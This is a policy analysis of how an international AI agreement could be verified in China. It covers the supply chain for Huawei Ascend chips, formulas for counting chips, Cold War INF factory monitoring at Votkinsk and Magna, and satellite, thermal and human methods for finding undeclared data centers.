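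CXMT still needs foreign equipment, and restrictions on importing it have slowed the company's expansion. Its accounts are of little use for working out how many stacks it makes. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was more than seven times what it was a year earlier, but the company attributes the rise to higher memory prices as well as higher output, and most kinds of memory it sells are not for AI chips.

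Epoch AI estimated the amount of smuggled HBM from the monthly revenue reports of CoAsia and Faraday, two distributors of Samsung memory that allegedly supply the smugglers. It treated any revenue above the usual level as sales of smuggled HBM, converted it to gigabytes at an assumed $15 each, and assumed that Huawei got 80 percent. This method would count any other surge in sales as smuggling and miss every distributor that doesn't publish monthly figures. Epoch AI calls the result speculative. The estimate still shows how much an analyst can learn from a foreign company's routine filings, but analysts have no comparable source for deliveries from CXMT to Huawei.

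Half of this year's Ascend chips may contain no true HBM at all. Huawei sells a version of the 950, the 950PR, for the early stage of answering a query, which needs a lot of arithmetic but less memory speed. Huawei calls its memory HBM, but Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the cheaper and slower memory found in phones. The evidence is the chip's modest memory speed and a purported photograph in which the memory sits too far from the processor to be HBM. Epoch AI's estimate of how Huawei's 1.5 million chips for 2026 divide up is:

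| Chip | Likely memory source | Units |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Inspectors who counted only Chinese-made HBM would account for fewer than one in six of these chips.

### Packaging, testing and delivery

Packaging joins the dies and the memory on a base that carries thousands of tiny wires between them. China is strong in packaging, and companies such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades. Huawei hasn't disclosed which companies package the 950 or at how many plants.

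Many of the machines for grinding, cutting and bonding chips still come from abroad, from companies like DISCO in Japan, EV Group in Austria and Besi in the Netherlands. Most of them fall outside export controls, so no license application records their intended use. Besi reports its sales by region, and China's share rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. Epoch AI calls this a noisy signal. It is even noisier for Ascend production, because Epoch AI follows Besi as the leading maker of one kind of machine for hybrid bonding, which joins dies directly by their copper contacts, and Huawei doesn't plan to use that technique in an Ascend chip until 2030. EV Group is privately owned and publishes no accounts.

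Testing separates working chips from defective ones. The test records probably contain the most accurate count of finished chips in the supply chain, but they stay with Huawei and its contractors.

Server assembly is the least documented step. Huawei sells many of its chips in large systems, such as the CloudMatrix 384, which fills 16 racks, and the Atlas 950, which links up to 8,192 chips. Outsiders can get some information about this step from Huawei's announcements and market researchers' shipment surveys. After assembly, their next chance to find the chips is at the buyer's data center.

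Huawei's chips are somewhat harder to hide because each one is less powerful. By Epoch AI's figures for 2026, it takes about 17,000 Ascends to provide 10,000 H100-equivalents, but only about 2,600 of Nvidia's current chips. To divert a given amount of computing power from domestic production, a Chinese official would have to hide more than six times as many chips as if they were Nvidia's.

### The same steps for an Nvidia chip

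TSMC makes and packages most of Nvidia's chips, using memory from South Korean and American suppliers. Server makers in several countries then build the chips into machines for customers around the world. Every company that carries out the main steps is American or based in a country allied or friendly to the United States, and most publish financial accounts.

American officials can also question these companies directly. When Nvidia applied to sell its H200 to China, IFP wrote questions for the Commerce Department to ask Nvidia and its suppliers about how the orders would use scarce wafers, memory and packaging capacity. American officials can't expect SMIC to answer such questions.

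| Step | Huawei Ascend | What outsiders can learn | Nvidia | What Washington can learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | HiSilicon | Published plans and specifications | Nvidia | Company filings and answers to officials |
| Wafers | SMIC, at one known 7-nanometer plant in early 2025 and perhaps more now | Plant locations, imports of machines, the maker of a sampled die | TSMC, with two or three plants for most AI chips | Production records, if TSMC cooperates |
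| Memory | Foreign stockpile, smugglers, CXMT and XMC | Past foreign sales, distributors' revenue, CXMT's total sales | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Sales to each customer, if they cooperate |
| Packaging and testing | Chinese contractors at undisclosed plants | Toolmakers' sales to China, a weak clue | Mostly TSMC | Numbers of finished chips, if TSMC cooperates |
| Servers and delivery | Huawei, almost entirely to buyers in China | Market surveys and large announced clusters | Server makers in several countries | Licenses, customs entries and customer checks, except where smugglers evade them |

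### What Washington loses when a buyer switches

Outsiders lose the most information when a Chinese company buys a Huawei Ascend instead of a licensed Nvidia H200. Nvidia would have known the buyer, the date and the number of chips. The license would also have set an upper limit on the total, which Huawei's sales don't have. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) calculated that the January rule on H200 exports could give China the equivalent of at most 2.3 million H200s.

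Domestic production also removes the exporter's checks on its customers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes how sellers can search corporate filings for a buyer's hidden owners and compare the stated use of the chips with the customer's known business. These checks happen before the sale, and IAPS acknowledges that the ownership searches cannot serve as ongoing monitoring. But the checks do give investigators a name and a stated purpose to return to later.

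None of this worked perfectly. In one recent year, customers with billing addresses in Singapore accounted for 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue, but only 2 percent of its shipments by value went there. *The Information* reported in 2024 that when smugglers heard an inspection was coming, some copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and put them on other machines. CSIS describes both cases, which show that even a misleading record can be useful, because someone can compare it with another. Outsiders usually have no such record of Huawei's domestic sales to check.

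Outsiders can still see the plants. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret plant for frontier AI chips infeasible today because it would have to be so large and complex, and they expect it to remain so for the next few years. A chip plant also buys machines for years before it produces anything. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei's network spent $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024 alone, making it the fourth-largest buyer in the world. More than half of the equipment came from American companies. A buyer that large is hard to miss, even when it uses dozens of company names.

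The United States could probably find out without Beijing's help that China was expanding chip production, and roughly where. It would have much more trouble finding out how many chips China made and who got them.

### Is a Huawei chip harder to count than a smuggled one?

Domestic production makes China's computing power less visible only where Chinese chips replace ones that somebody was recording. Many of the Nvidia chips in China were smuggled in, and no seller has an accurate list of where those chips went.

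ChinaTalk's estimates of China's computing power suggest that Chinese-made chips are harder to count than legally imported ones but much easier to count than smuggled ones. The top of its 90 percent range is about 1.4 times the bottom for legal imports, twice the bottom for Chinese-made chips, and seven times the bottom for smuggled chips.

The comparison slightly overstates how much outsiders can see of the domestic chain. ChinaTalk relied on company reports, which Huawei could stop publishing. Its range may also be too narrow, as forecasts of Huawei's 2025 output suggest: they run from the US government's 200,000 chips to 800,000 in McGuire's most aggressive case. Smuggled chips are also easier to investigate in one respect, because Nvidia and TSMC know how many chips they made and the smuggled ones must be part of that total.

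Under an agreement, though, the domestic supply chain would have a bigger advantage over smuggling, because Beijing could order Huawei to hand over its sales ledger and inspectors could compare it with the records of SMIC and CXMT. Smuggled chips pass through brokers and front companies in several countries, and many of these intermediaries have good reason to destroy their records, so Beijing could not produce an accurate ledger of those chips even if it wanted to.

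Whether Washington gains or loses therefore depends on which chips Huawei's output displaces. So far, it has probably displaced more licensed chips than smuggled ones. Beijing has held up licensed imports of Nvidia's H20 and H200, while the shortage of computing power keeps smuggling profitable. Huawei would have to make far more chips before Chinese companies lost interest in smuggled Nvidia hardware.

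### Memory, wafers or packaging?

Scher and colleagues propose monitoring nearly every step of the supply chain: memory, dies, packaging, testing, server assembly and the most advanced lithography machines. If the United States had to concentrate on one part of the Chinese chain, the best choice would depend on whether inspectors could enter the facilities.

Wafer plants are the best part of the supply chain for outsiders to monitor without access to the sites. There are few of them, they are enormous, and a new one is easy to spot long before it starts production. But estimating the number of finished AI chips from wafer production requires many guesses, including the yield and the share of wafers used for phone chips.

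Memory limits output more tightly for now, at least for the chips best suited to training. HBM goes mostly into AI processors, and Huawei is short of it. But a designer can get around a shortage by accepting slower memory, as Huawei did with the 950PR, and a treaty that counted only HBM would give Huawei another reason to do so. The limit will also loosen. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase its HBM wafer starts from 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 two years later. This year, Nvidia could have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei's domestic suppliers provide, and Epoch AI expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028.

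With Beijing's cooperation, packaging and testing would be the best place to count chips. Every Ascend has to go through them, whatever kind of memory it uses, and most of the defective dies are gone by then, so inspectors would not have to guess at yield. But packaging plants look ordinary and are relatively numerous, and their equipment is easy to buy, so a count at the declared plants would be of little use unless inspectors also compared it with the supply of wafers and memory. Counts from all three steps would be more useful together than any one alone. If SMIC delivered two million good dies and the packaging plants received 1.6 million, inspectors would need an explanation for the other 400,000.

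The choice will also change as Chinese toolmakers improve. Patel and colleagues expect them to take over the easier kinds of equipment first, whatever Washington does. They expect AMEC in Shanghai, for example, to win much of the market for certain etching machines. Some Chinese plants install a domestic machine beside a foreign one and run the same experiments on both until the domestic machine performs well enough. After the switch, the plant no longer buys that kind of machine from a foreign seller, and eventually it no longer needs a foreign engineer to service it.

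Packaging could be among the first steps where outsiders lose this evidence. The Chinese toolmaker Naura unveiled a hybrid bonding machine in March 2026, and another, Hwatsing, makes machines that polish the surfaces before bonding. Outsiders would keep the evidence longer for HBM, because Chinese memory makers still need advanced foreign machines to cut and fill the vertical connections through each stack. Lithography will probably be last. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese machines to replace the advanced ones now under export controls until after 2030.

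Huawei is working on it at research sites in Shanghai and Shenzhen. Taylor Ogan, a Shenzhen-based investor quoted by CSIS, has pointed out that anyone can see the larger site on Google Earth, on land that was previously empty. If China replaced all its foreign tools, American monitoring of the whole chain would be reduced to roughly that, clear images of large buildings, plus whatever people inside were willing to tell. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend tracking chipmaking machines along with chips as the computing power needed for a violation falls. There is good reason to start early in China, because sales records of the foreign machines already there will help only while those machines still do most of the chipmaking.

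### What China can see of American chips

Beijing, by contrast, has plenty of public information about Nvidia's production but lacks authority over the companies involved. Nvidia's chief executive has announced roughly how many chips the company will make in a year, and the big American cloud companies report their spending on data centers. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix all have plants in China, which may give Beijing some leverage, but they make Nvidia's chips and memory elsewhere and have more to fear from Washington.

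In 2023, Chinese intelligence services also broke into the email accounts of US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and other officials, apparently to learn about export controls. Stolen documents could help Beijing check what Washington tells it, but it could hardly present them to a joint inspectorate.

The harder task for China would be finding the chips once they leave the factory. Epoch AI tried to trace 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide from public sources. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it matched 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but located the buildings that house only about 15 percent of the total. Another 3.4 million chips outside China belong to smaller companies or unidentified owners. That is more chips than Epoch AI thinks Huawei made in 2025 and 2026 combined, and most are probably more powerful than Huawei's.

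Epoch AI was looking only for large sites, so a government could find more. But American companies put their chips in many countries, while nearly all of Huawei's stay in China. The United States would need China's permission to look for Huawei's Ascend chips. China would need permission from the United States and every other country with a large data center to check on Nvidia's chips. Some of those countries, like the United Arab Emirates, agreed to American security conditions to get the chips.

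## Counting chips from the factory gate

To find out whether a country is hiding AI chips, inspectors would compare the number it should have with the number it has declared. This method, chip accounting, comes down to one sum:

**undeclared chips = opening stock + domestic output + imports − retired chips − declared chips**

The opening stock is every AI chip in the country on the day the agreement begins. Domestic output and imports, legal or smuggled, add to it. Inspectors would total each chip model separately and then convert the results to H100-equivalents, because a missing H200 matters much more than a missing H20.

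Declared chips are relatively easy to verify. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that inspectors visit the declared data centers, count the chips and install cameras to check that they stay there. A state could still report working chips as broken and move them elsewhere. To address this, Scher and colleagues' MIRI draft would count a broken chip as a working one until inspectors have overseen its destruction. Nobody could sell its parts without permission.

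If China only imported its chips, domestic output would be zero. Because it makes its own, inspectors need another formula:

**domestic output = wafers × candidate dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip**

A candidate die is any die printed on a wafer, whether or not it works, and the yield is the share that do.

### A worked example

A hypothetical plant uses 60,000 wafers a year for AI chips. Each wafer holds 80 candidate dies and each chip needs two good ones, figures that match estimates for Huawei's Ascend 910C. The plant prints 4.8 million dies a year. At a 40 percent yield, 1.92 million of them are good, enough for 960,000 chips. At a 50 percent yield, the plant makes 1.2 million chips.

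If each chip has 0.8 of an H100's computing power, the difference is 192,000 H100-equivalents, or nearly two clusters of 100,000. A government whose plant achieved a 50 percent yield could declare 40 percent and hide the extra chips. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions about training speed, the hidden chips would reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in about an hour and a half, and the highest ceiling in the published proposals, 10²⁷, in two months.

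The terms are multiplied together, so their errors compound. If inspectors were also unsure of the number of wafers by 10 percent either way, the possible output would run from 864,000 to 1.32 million chips, a range almost twice as wide. If a quarter of the chips failed in packaging, as CSIS's sources reported for the 910C, the gap would fall to 144,000 H100-equivalents. But inspectors wouldn't know the failure rate either, though the plant's owner would.

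If a plant understated its yield by the same amount every year, the errors would add up, and the hidden stock would grow by another 192,000 H100-equivalents each time.

### What inspectors gain from access

Counting memory would narrow the range. Suppose each chip needs eight stacks of HBM and inspectors can account for a total supply of eight million stacks. The plant can't have made more than a million chips, whatever its yield, so the figure must be between 960,000 and a million. This only works if every chip uses HBM and the inspectors also know about stockpiled and smuggled memory.

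If inspectors could count finished chips as they left the testing line, they would no longer need to know the yield. If the plant made a million chips and the inspectors missed one in a hundred, they would fail to count 10,000.

| What inspectors can count | Chips in doubt each year | H100-equivalents in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers only | 240,000 | 192,000 |
| Wafers and memory stacks | 40,000 | 32,000 |
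| Finished chips, missing 1 percent | 10,000 | 8,000 |

Whether an error of 8,000 H100-equivalents is tolerable depends on the agreement. A single data center holding all of them would be small enough for satellites to miss, but it would need about four years to reach 10²⁷ operations. Under an agreement with that ceiling, inspectors at the testing plants could probably count well enough. Counting alone would not be enough under the MIRI draft, because the same chips would fill 500 clusters of the largest size that the draft leaves unmonitored.

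### Is the yield a bigger problem than smuggling?

Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. That range is 1.31 million wide, nearly seven times the gap in the example. Scher and colleagues' rough range of 100,000 to a million smuggled H100s is not much narrower.

The comparison understates the uncertainty from domestic production, because the smuggling estimate covers several years and the example covers one year at a modest plant. With the same uncertainty about yield, a plant that used 34,000 wafers a month for AI chips would in one year create an uncertainty as wide as Epoch AI's whole interval. SMIC's reported target for the end of 2025 was 50,000 wafers a month, including those for phone chips. If China's output keeps growing and foreigners can see only the wafer plants, yield could become a bigger source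 of error than smuggling.

Domestic production could therefore make the count more or less accurate, depending on whether Beijing lets inspectors stand at the end of the testing line. Every Huawei chip that replaces a smuggled Nvidia chip improves the count if inspectors have that access, but every one that replaces a licensed import makes it worse if they don't. This is an inference from the arithmetic, as nobody has yet tried to count a national chip industry this way.

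### Registers and plant inspections

By Koopmanschap and Barten's classification, seven of the eight published proposals include a register of chip locations and six include tracking chips from production, but only three include inspections of chip plants. Relying on registers made sense when most records of China's chips came from foreign sellers. But a register of Chinese-made chips contains only what Beijing chooses to report, unless someone else counts the chips at the factory.

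The MIRI draft describes the register in the most detail. Within 120 days of the agreement's start, each state would list the location, type and number of chips in every cluster above the limit of 16 H100-equivalents, with serial numbers where they exist. It would update the list at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. The agreement's technical body would have to approve each move before it began, and inspectors could watch it.

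Scher and colleagues leave the methods for tracking new chips to an annex they haven't written, which would have to settle most of the difficult questions, including how to recognize an AI chip. They concede that a chip's function is hard to tell from the outside, but argue that a large amount of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and specialized circuits identify an AI chip. Inspectors would therefore need to X-ray or open some of the packages, and they might still miss an AI chip that uses slower memory.

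They also expect sales records to help expose secret government projects, because even a classified program will probably have bought its chips through traceable channels. That assumption is reasonable for a program that runs on Nvidia chips but much weaker if the supplier is Huawei, because Beijing could tell both the buyer and the seller to keep the sale out of their records.

China would have a different difficulty counting American chips, because most of the relevant factories are in Taiwan. Scher and colleagues suggest that chip inspections could follow a nuclear precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear sites under an agreement with the agency and the United States. A similar arrangement for chips would need Taipei to let the inspectors in. It would also have to satisfy Beijing, which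 would want its own inspectors at TSMC's plants or a very good reason to trust someone else's.

### Votkinsk and Magna

The United States and the Soviet Union had to verify arms agreements without a shared supply chain. Neither bought missiles from the other, so they had no export licenses or foreign sales records to consult. Starting in 1988, they posted inspectors outside each other's factories.

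The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, an official history, the treaty let each side station up to 30 inspectors at one plant in the other country, day and night, for up to 13 years. The Americans went to Votkinsk, a closed city in the Urals where the Soviets had assembled several of the banned missiles. The Soviets went to the Hercules plant in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II. Both teams watched the exits and patrolled the fence, but they could not go inside.

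At Votkinsk, the Americans mainly had to identify missiles rather than count them. The plant still made the SS-25, a legal missile whose first stage resembled that of the banned SS-20. The two also traveled in similar canisters and railcars. One of the few clear differences was the length of the second stage, 3.07 meters in the SS-25 and 2.87 in the SS-20. The treaty allowed the Americans to weigh and measure any railcar big enough to hold a banned missile and to scan its contents. Eight times a year, they could also have a canister opened and look inside.

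At Magna, 400 to 500 vehicles went in and out each week. The Soviets used a measuring tape and a fixed rod to check whether any cargo was as big as the first stage of a Pershing II.

Soviet negotiators themselves proposed the scanning equipment for Votkinsk, presumably because they wanted to keep making the SS-25. The MIRI draft would give Beijing a similar incentive, since it would stop production at any chip plant that inspectors couldn't track.

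### What the inspections cost

The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990) estimated what the two sites cost the United States, in 1990 dollars:

| | Votkinsk | Magna |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up the site | $45–50 million | $105–110 million |
| Running it for a year | $10–20 million | $20–30 million |

Hosting inspectors cost the United States about twice as much as sending them. At Magna, the Americans reportedly spent around $100 million protecting communications in the area from Soviet eavesdropping. The X-ray machine for Votkinsk cost about $40 million, including development.

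The whole inspection program was expensive at first. The American agency in charge expected to spend $82.9 million in 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Teams Ready to Monitor Soviet INF Compliance*. *Verification Technologies* (1990), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for Congress, put the agency's direct costs for INF inspections at about $40 million a year.

Cost is unlikely to prevent a similar scheme for chips. At Votkinsk's running costs, monitoring 20 plants would cost $200 million to $400 million a year in 1990 dollars. Even if chip plants needed several times as many inspectors, the cost would be small for an industry in which SMIC alone took in $3.19 billion in one recent quarter. Protecting the plants' secrets could well cost more than counting their output, as it did in Utah.

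### The fight over the X-ray machine

The worst dispute at Votkinsk was about CargoScan, the American X-ray system for the railcars. The Congressional Budget Office reported that the Soviets feared it would reveal more about the SS-25 than the length of one stage, even though the Americans had designed it not to.

The Americans had CargoScan ready in January 1990. In February, Soviet officials objected to the way it stored images on magnetic tape, to the operating procedures and to the safety of the X-rays. On March 1 a railcar carrying a missile left the plant, and the Soviets refused to let it through the scanner. It sat in a building in the American compound for eight days while the two governments argued. On March 9 the Soviets took the railcar away, and two more missiles left the same day without being scanned.

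The American commander photographed the railcar and used his right to have its canister opened. Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and experts from both sides went to Votkinsk and worked out new procedures in five days. CargoScan was in use by the end of March, about 20 months after the first inspectors arrived.

Throughout that time, the Americans had to rely on measuring tapes and opening canisters. Inspectors at a chip plant would need a similar fallback, such as the right to cut open a few randomly chosen sealed packages. A machine that counts chips automatically would be much more useful, but the host government could spend months questioning what else the machine recorded.

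Negotiators of the next treaty, START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, tried to settle such questions beforehand. The U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty Annex 9 to the Inspection Protocol* lists the equipment inspectors could install at a monitored plant and even gives them the right to keep spare parts there.

START monitoring was also smaller than planned. The Congressional Budget Office had expected inspectors at four or five sites in each country, but they ended up at two in the former Soviet Union and one in the United States, according to DTRA, the American defense agency that took over the inspections. INF monitoring at Votkinsk and Magna stopped on May 31, 2001, when the treaty's inspection rights ran out.

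The Americans stayed at Votkinsk until START expired in December 2009. The Washington Times (2009) reported that the Obama administration had decided not to seek an agreement to keep them there. The next treaty, New START, relied on periodic inspections and data exchanges instead. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, suggest that continuous monitoring was expensive and that the two countries had come to trust each other more. That trust didn't last, and Russia halted inspections under New START in August 2022, more than 12 years after the Americans left Votkinsk.

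### How far chips resemble missiles

The INF precedent shows that two rivals with separate industries can let each other's inspectors stand outside a sensitive factory for years. It is weaker evidence on whether those inspectors could count chips.

A missile stage is several meters long and leaves the factory by rail, while a chip fits in a coat pocket. The plant in the example would make roughly 2,600 to 3,300 chips a day, too many for 30 people with a measuring tape to check. Inspectors would need machines to count the trays, and they would have to compare the counts with the plant's own test logs and search everything else that left the plant, including the garbage. About 12,500 of the example's chips would equal 10,000 H100-equivalents. That many would be hard to carry out by hand but could be hidden in a few trucks.

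The INF Treaty also banned a whole class of missile. One SS-20 leaving the plant would have been a violation, and the Soviets would have had no legal SS-20 bases where they could hide one. OTA considered a ban much easier to monitor than a limit on numbers, because the crews and repair shops for legal missiles can also serve identical illegal ones. An AI agreement would almost certainly leave most chips legal. A hidden Ascend would look exactly like a declared one, and the same company could repair both.

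OTA thought tags could help. Inspectors would attach one to a major part of each missile as it left the declared factory, and a missile without a valid tag would be illegal wherever it turned up. Under the same rule for chips, inspectors could prove a violation by finding a single chip without a valid tag, even if they didn't know how many others were missing. The technology was not fully trusted in 1990 because a determined state might counterfeit a few tags. Smugglers have already copied the serial numbers of Nvidia servers. But a state that wanted to fill a large data center with illegal chips would need thousands of good forgeries.

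Tags would also help against what arms controllers called hot bunking, in which extra missiles rotate through legal bases so that the number present always looks right. The MIRI draft prohibits rotating chips among sites to defeat monitoring, and surprise tag checks would be one way to enforce the ban.

Chips are harder to track than missiles because they are in civilian use. The missiles made at Votkinsk went to military units, while Ascends go to cloud companies, AI laboratories and other commercial buyers. The plant that makes the Ascends' processors also makes phone chips, which no treaty would cover, so inspectors at its gate would spend much of their time on irrelevant goods. This is another reason to station inspectors at packaging and testing plants, if Huawei uses separate lines for its AI chips there.

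In one respect, chips are easier to verify than nuclear missiles. A single AI chip is not dangerous the way a single missile is, so an agreement could tolerate a small error. According to the Congressional Budget Office, the United States wanted verification in the 1970s to be "adequate", meaning that it would very probably catch any violation big enough to matter militarily, while the Reagan administration wanted it to be "effective", meaning that it would catch practically any violation. A chip count could perhaps meet the older standard, but it is very unlikely to meet the newer one.

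### Chips made before the agreement

Even perfect monitoring of the factories would not reveal chips that had left before the inspectors arrived. These chips are part of the opening stock in the formula, and an error in that figure carries over into every later year's total.

OTA worried about the same possibility with mobile missiles. The Soviets could build extra missiles and launchers before START took effect, store them, and bring them out later. OTA recommended monitoring production and final assembly, which is the best way to stop such a stockpile from growing but can't uncover one that already exists.

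Under the INF Treaty, each side declared its opening stocks and let the other side's inspectors check them. Over 60 days, American inspectors checked the missiles at all 133 declared Soviet bases, and Soviet inspectors did the same at 31 American ones. Neither side had the right to inspect a site the other had not declared. If the Soviets had kept some SS-20s in an undeclared warehouse, American intelligence would have had to find them.

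The starting stock of AI chips is already uncertain. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to their owners, and it attributes 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

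The limit is only as reliable as the total, which is much less certain for Huawei's chips than for Nvidia's. If Huawei made more chips than outsiders realize, the extra ones were never counted in the 20.2 million, so they are not among the 4.5 million untraced chips.

In ChinaTalk's tally from early 2026, the low and high estimates for Chinese-made chips alone differ by 540,000 H100-equivalents, nearly three times the yearly gap in the example. Smuggled chips would widen that range. Each year without an agreement adds another year's output that inspectors would have to reconstruct from records.

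Scher and colleagues would start with the biggest sites. Inspectors would begin monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth and those above 100 by the hundredth. The smallest covered clusters could take until the second year, even though the draft treaty gives governments only 120 days to register them all. This order makes sense because a few large facilities hold most of the chips. It would work less well against a government that had split up a hidden stock in advance.

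Scher and colleagues note that AI chips usually stay in service for only a few years, so a secret stock made in 2026 would be worn out or badly outdated by the early 2030s. But if algorithms kept improving, those chips could train more capable models in the meantime.

### What nuclear accounting shows

The IAEA does much the same calculation for uranium and plutonium. It takes the opening inventory, adds what comes in, subtracts what goes out, and compares the result with what inspectors find. The agency has more than 700 declared facilities to monitor, and according to Scher and colleagues, it uses over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. With the seals, inspectors don't have to remeasure everything on each visit. Sealing racks of chips could save inspectors work in the same way.

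None of that equipment can correct a false opening inventory. In 1992, North Korea gave the IAEA its first inventory and said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all on one occasion. Samples that inspectors took at the site indicated that it had done so several times. When the inspectors asked to examine two places where they suspected it had stored the waste, North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

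South Africa's first inventory was just as difficult to check, because the country had secretly built six nuclear weapons and taken them apart before it joined the treaty in 1991. But it gave inspectors the old operating records of its enrichment plant, and they used these to work out how much weapons-grade uranium the plant could have made. After a long investigation, the IAEA concluded that this estimate was consistent with the amount South Africa had declared.

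Chipmaking doesn't leave chemical traces that would show how many chips a plant made three years ago, so inspectors in China would depend on the kind of records that South Africa supplied. SMIC would have to hand over its wafer logs, and Huawei its test results and sales ledgers, going back to the first Ascend chips. The records would be easier to believe if the companies had agreed to preserve them, or deposited sealed copies, before negotiations gave anyone a reason to change them.

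## Finding undeclared data centers

Chip accounting can show how many chips are missing but not where they are. A foreign sales record would help investigators start looking because it names a buyer, who probably has offices, building permits and electricity bills. Investigators rarely have such a record for a Huawei chip, so they would have to search the country for buildings that look like data centers. They would have to keep searching if nobody can count the chips leaving Chinese factories.

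### What satellites can recognize

Seen from above, an AI data center stands out by its cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substation, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI often gets a precise address from a document such as a building permit, then uses a series of overhead images to date the construction. Even low-resolution images show when builders clear the land.

Cooling equipment is the most useful of the three features, but it looks less distinctive as sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the equipment at three sizes with what American commercial buildings use:

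| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | Power | Usual cooling equipment | How common the equipment is elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 3 percent of buildings under about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or beside the building | Hospitals, supermarkets and mid-size offices have them |
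| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | 43 percent of buildings have similar units |

The smallest of these sites fits in a shipping container, and the largest needs only about 2,000 square meters of floor space. Even the largest is small enough that a row of cooling towers next to it looks out of place.

Koopmanschap and Barten's threshold of about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, comes from a single project, a program Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. The program found every data center above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Since the sample included nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, these results would fit a threshold of 4 megawatts just as well. A better argument for a threshold near 10 megawatts is that cooling towers only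 make economic sense above 5 to 10 megawatts.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But Clymer's result doesn't show how well the program would work against a government that was hiding something.

Even after analysts recognize a data center, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cautions that satellite images are unlikely to show whether it is for AI. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably an undercount because it omits many Chinese sites. Inspectors with the right to enter could check a few hundred Chinese candidates, but analysts with only images would struggle to rule out the ordinary cloud facilities among them. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*,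 Epoch AI acknowledges on its website that even a perfect analysis of a data center may not show who uses it.

### Heat, vibration and sound

Infrared satellites can help show whether a site is running. A busy data center may stay within a narrow range of temperatures all day, while most buildings warm up and cool down. In December 2025, the British company SatVu (2025) published a thermal image of a data center in Rockdale, Texas, detailed enough to show activity in its cooling systems and substations. The site belongs to a bitcoin-mining company, and bitcoin mines also run hot around the clock, so steady heat alone does not show that a site is used for AI.

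The resolution of a thermal image limits how small a data center it can reveal. SatVu's image has a resolution of 3.5 meters, but Landsat 8, an American government satellite, has a thermal resolution of about 100 meters. Each Landsat pixel covers about 10,000 square meters, enough for five of the 2,000-square-meter buildings in Koopmanschap and Barten's example.

Satellites are much less useful for finding data centers under water. The Chinese company Highlander is the only company with commercial underwater data centers, according to Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* They calculate that even 100,000 H100-equivalents at the depth of today's sites, about 35 meters, would usually warm the surface by less than its natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5 degrees Celsius. Underwater microphones would have to be within roughly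 5 to 20 kilometers to detect a data center, usually inside the host country's territorial waters. Ships and wind farms also produce the same electrical hum as a data center.

Teague and colleagues nevertheless consider underwater sites an unlikely way to break a treaty. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and satellites can track them, so observers would probably notice the construction. The hardware used for large training runs also needs frequent repairs by hand, which would be hard to do underwater.

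Seismic sensors can pick up the vibration of fans and compressors at underground sites. The sensors have to be close by, so Koopmanschap and Barten regard them as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search a country.

### Paperwork and people

Building a data center creates records even when no foreign company is involved, including local government permits and delivery paperwork for transformers, generators and chillers. Some Chinese records are available to outsiders. *Hardwired Repression* (2026), by the research organization C4ADS, describes government documents from Xinjiang that mention American and Taiwanese technology across data center projects. Similar documents could presumably reveal projects that use Huawei's chips. But Beijing controls what local governments publish, and small projects leave fewer documents.

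People may be a better source of information than satellite images or paperwork. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six largely independent layers of verification, three of which depend on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think each layer could in principle verify compliance by itself. They treat satellite images and public information only as supplements because they consider them less robust.

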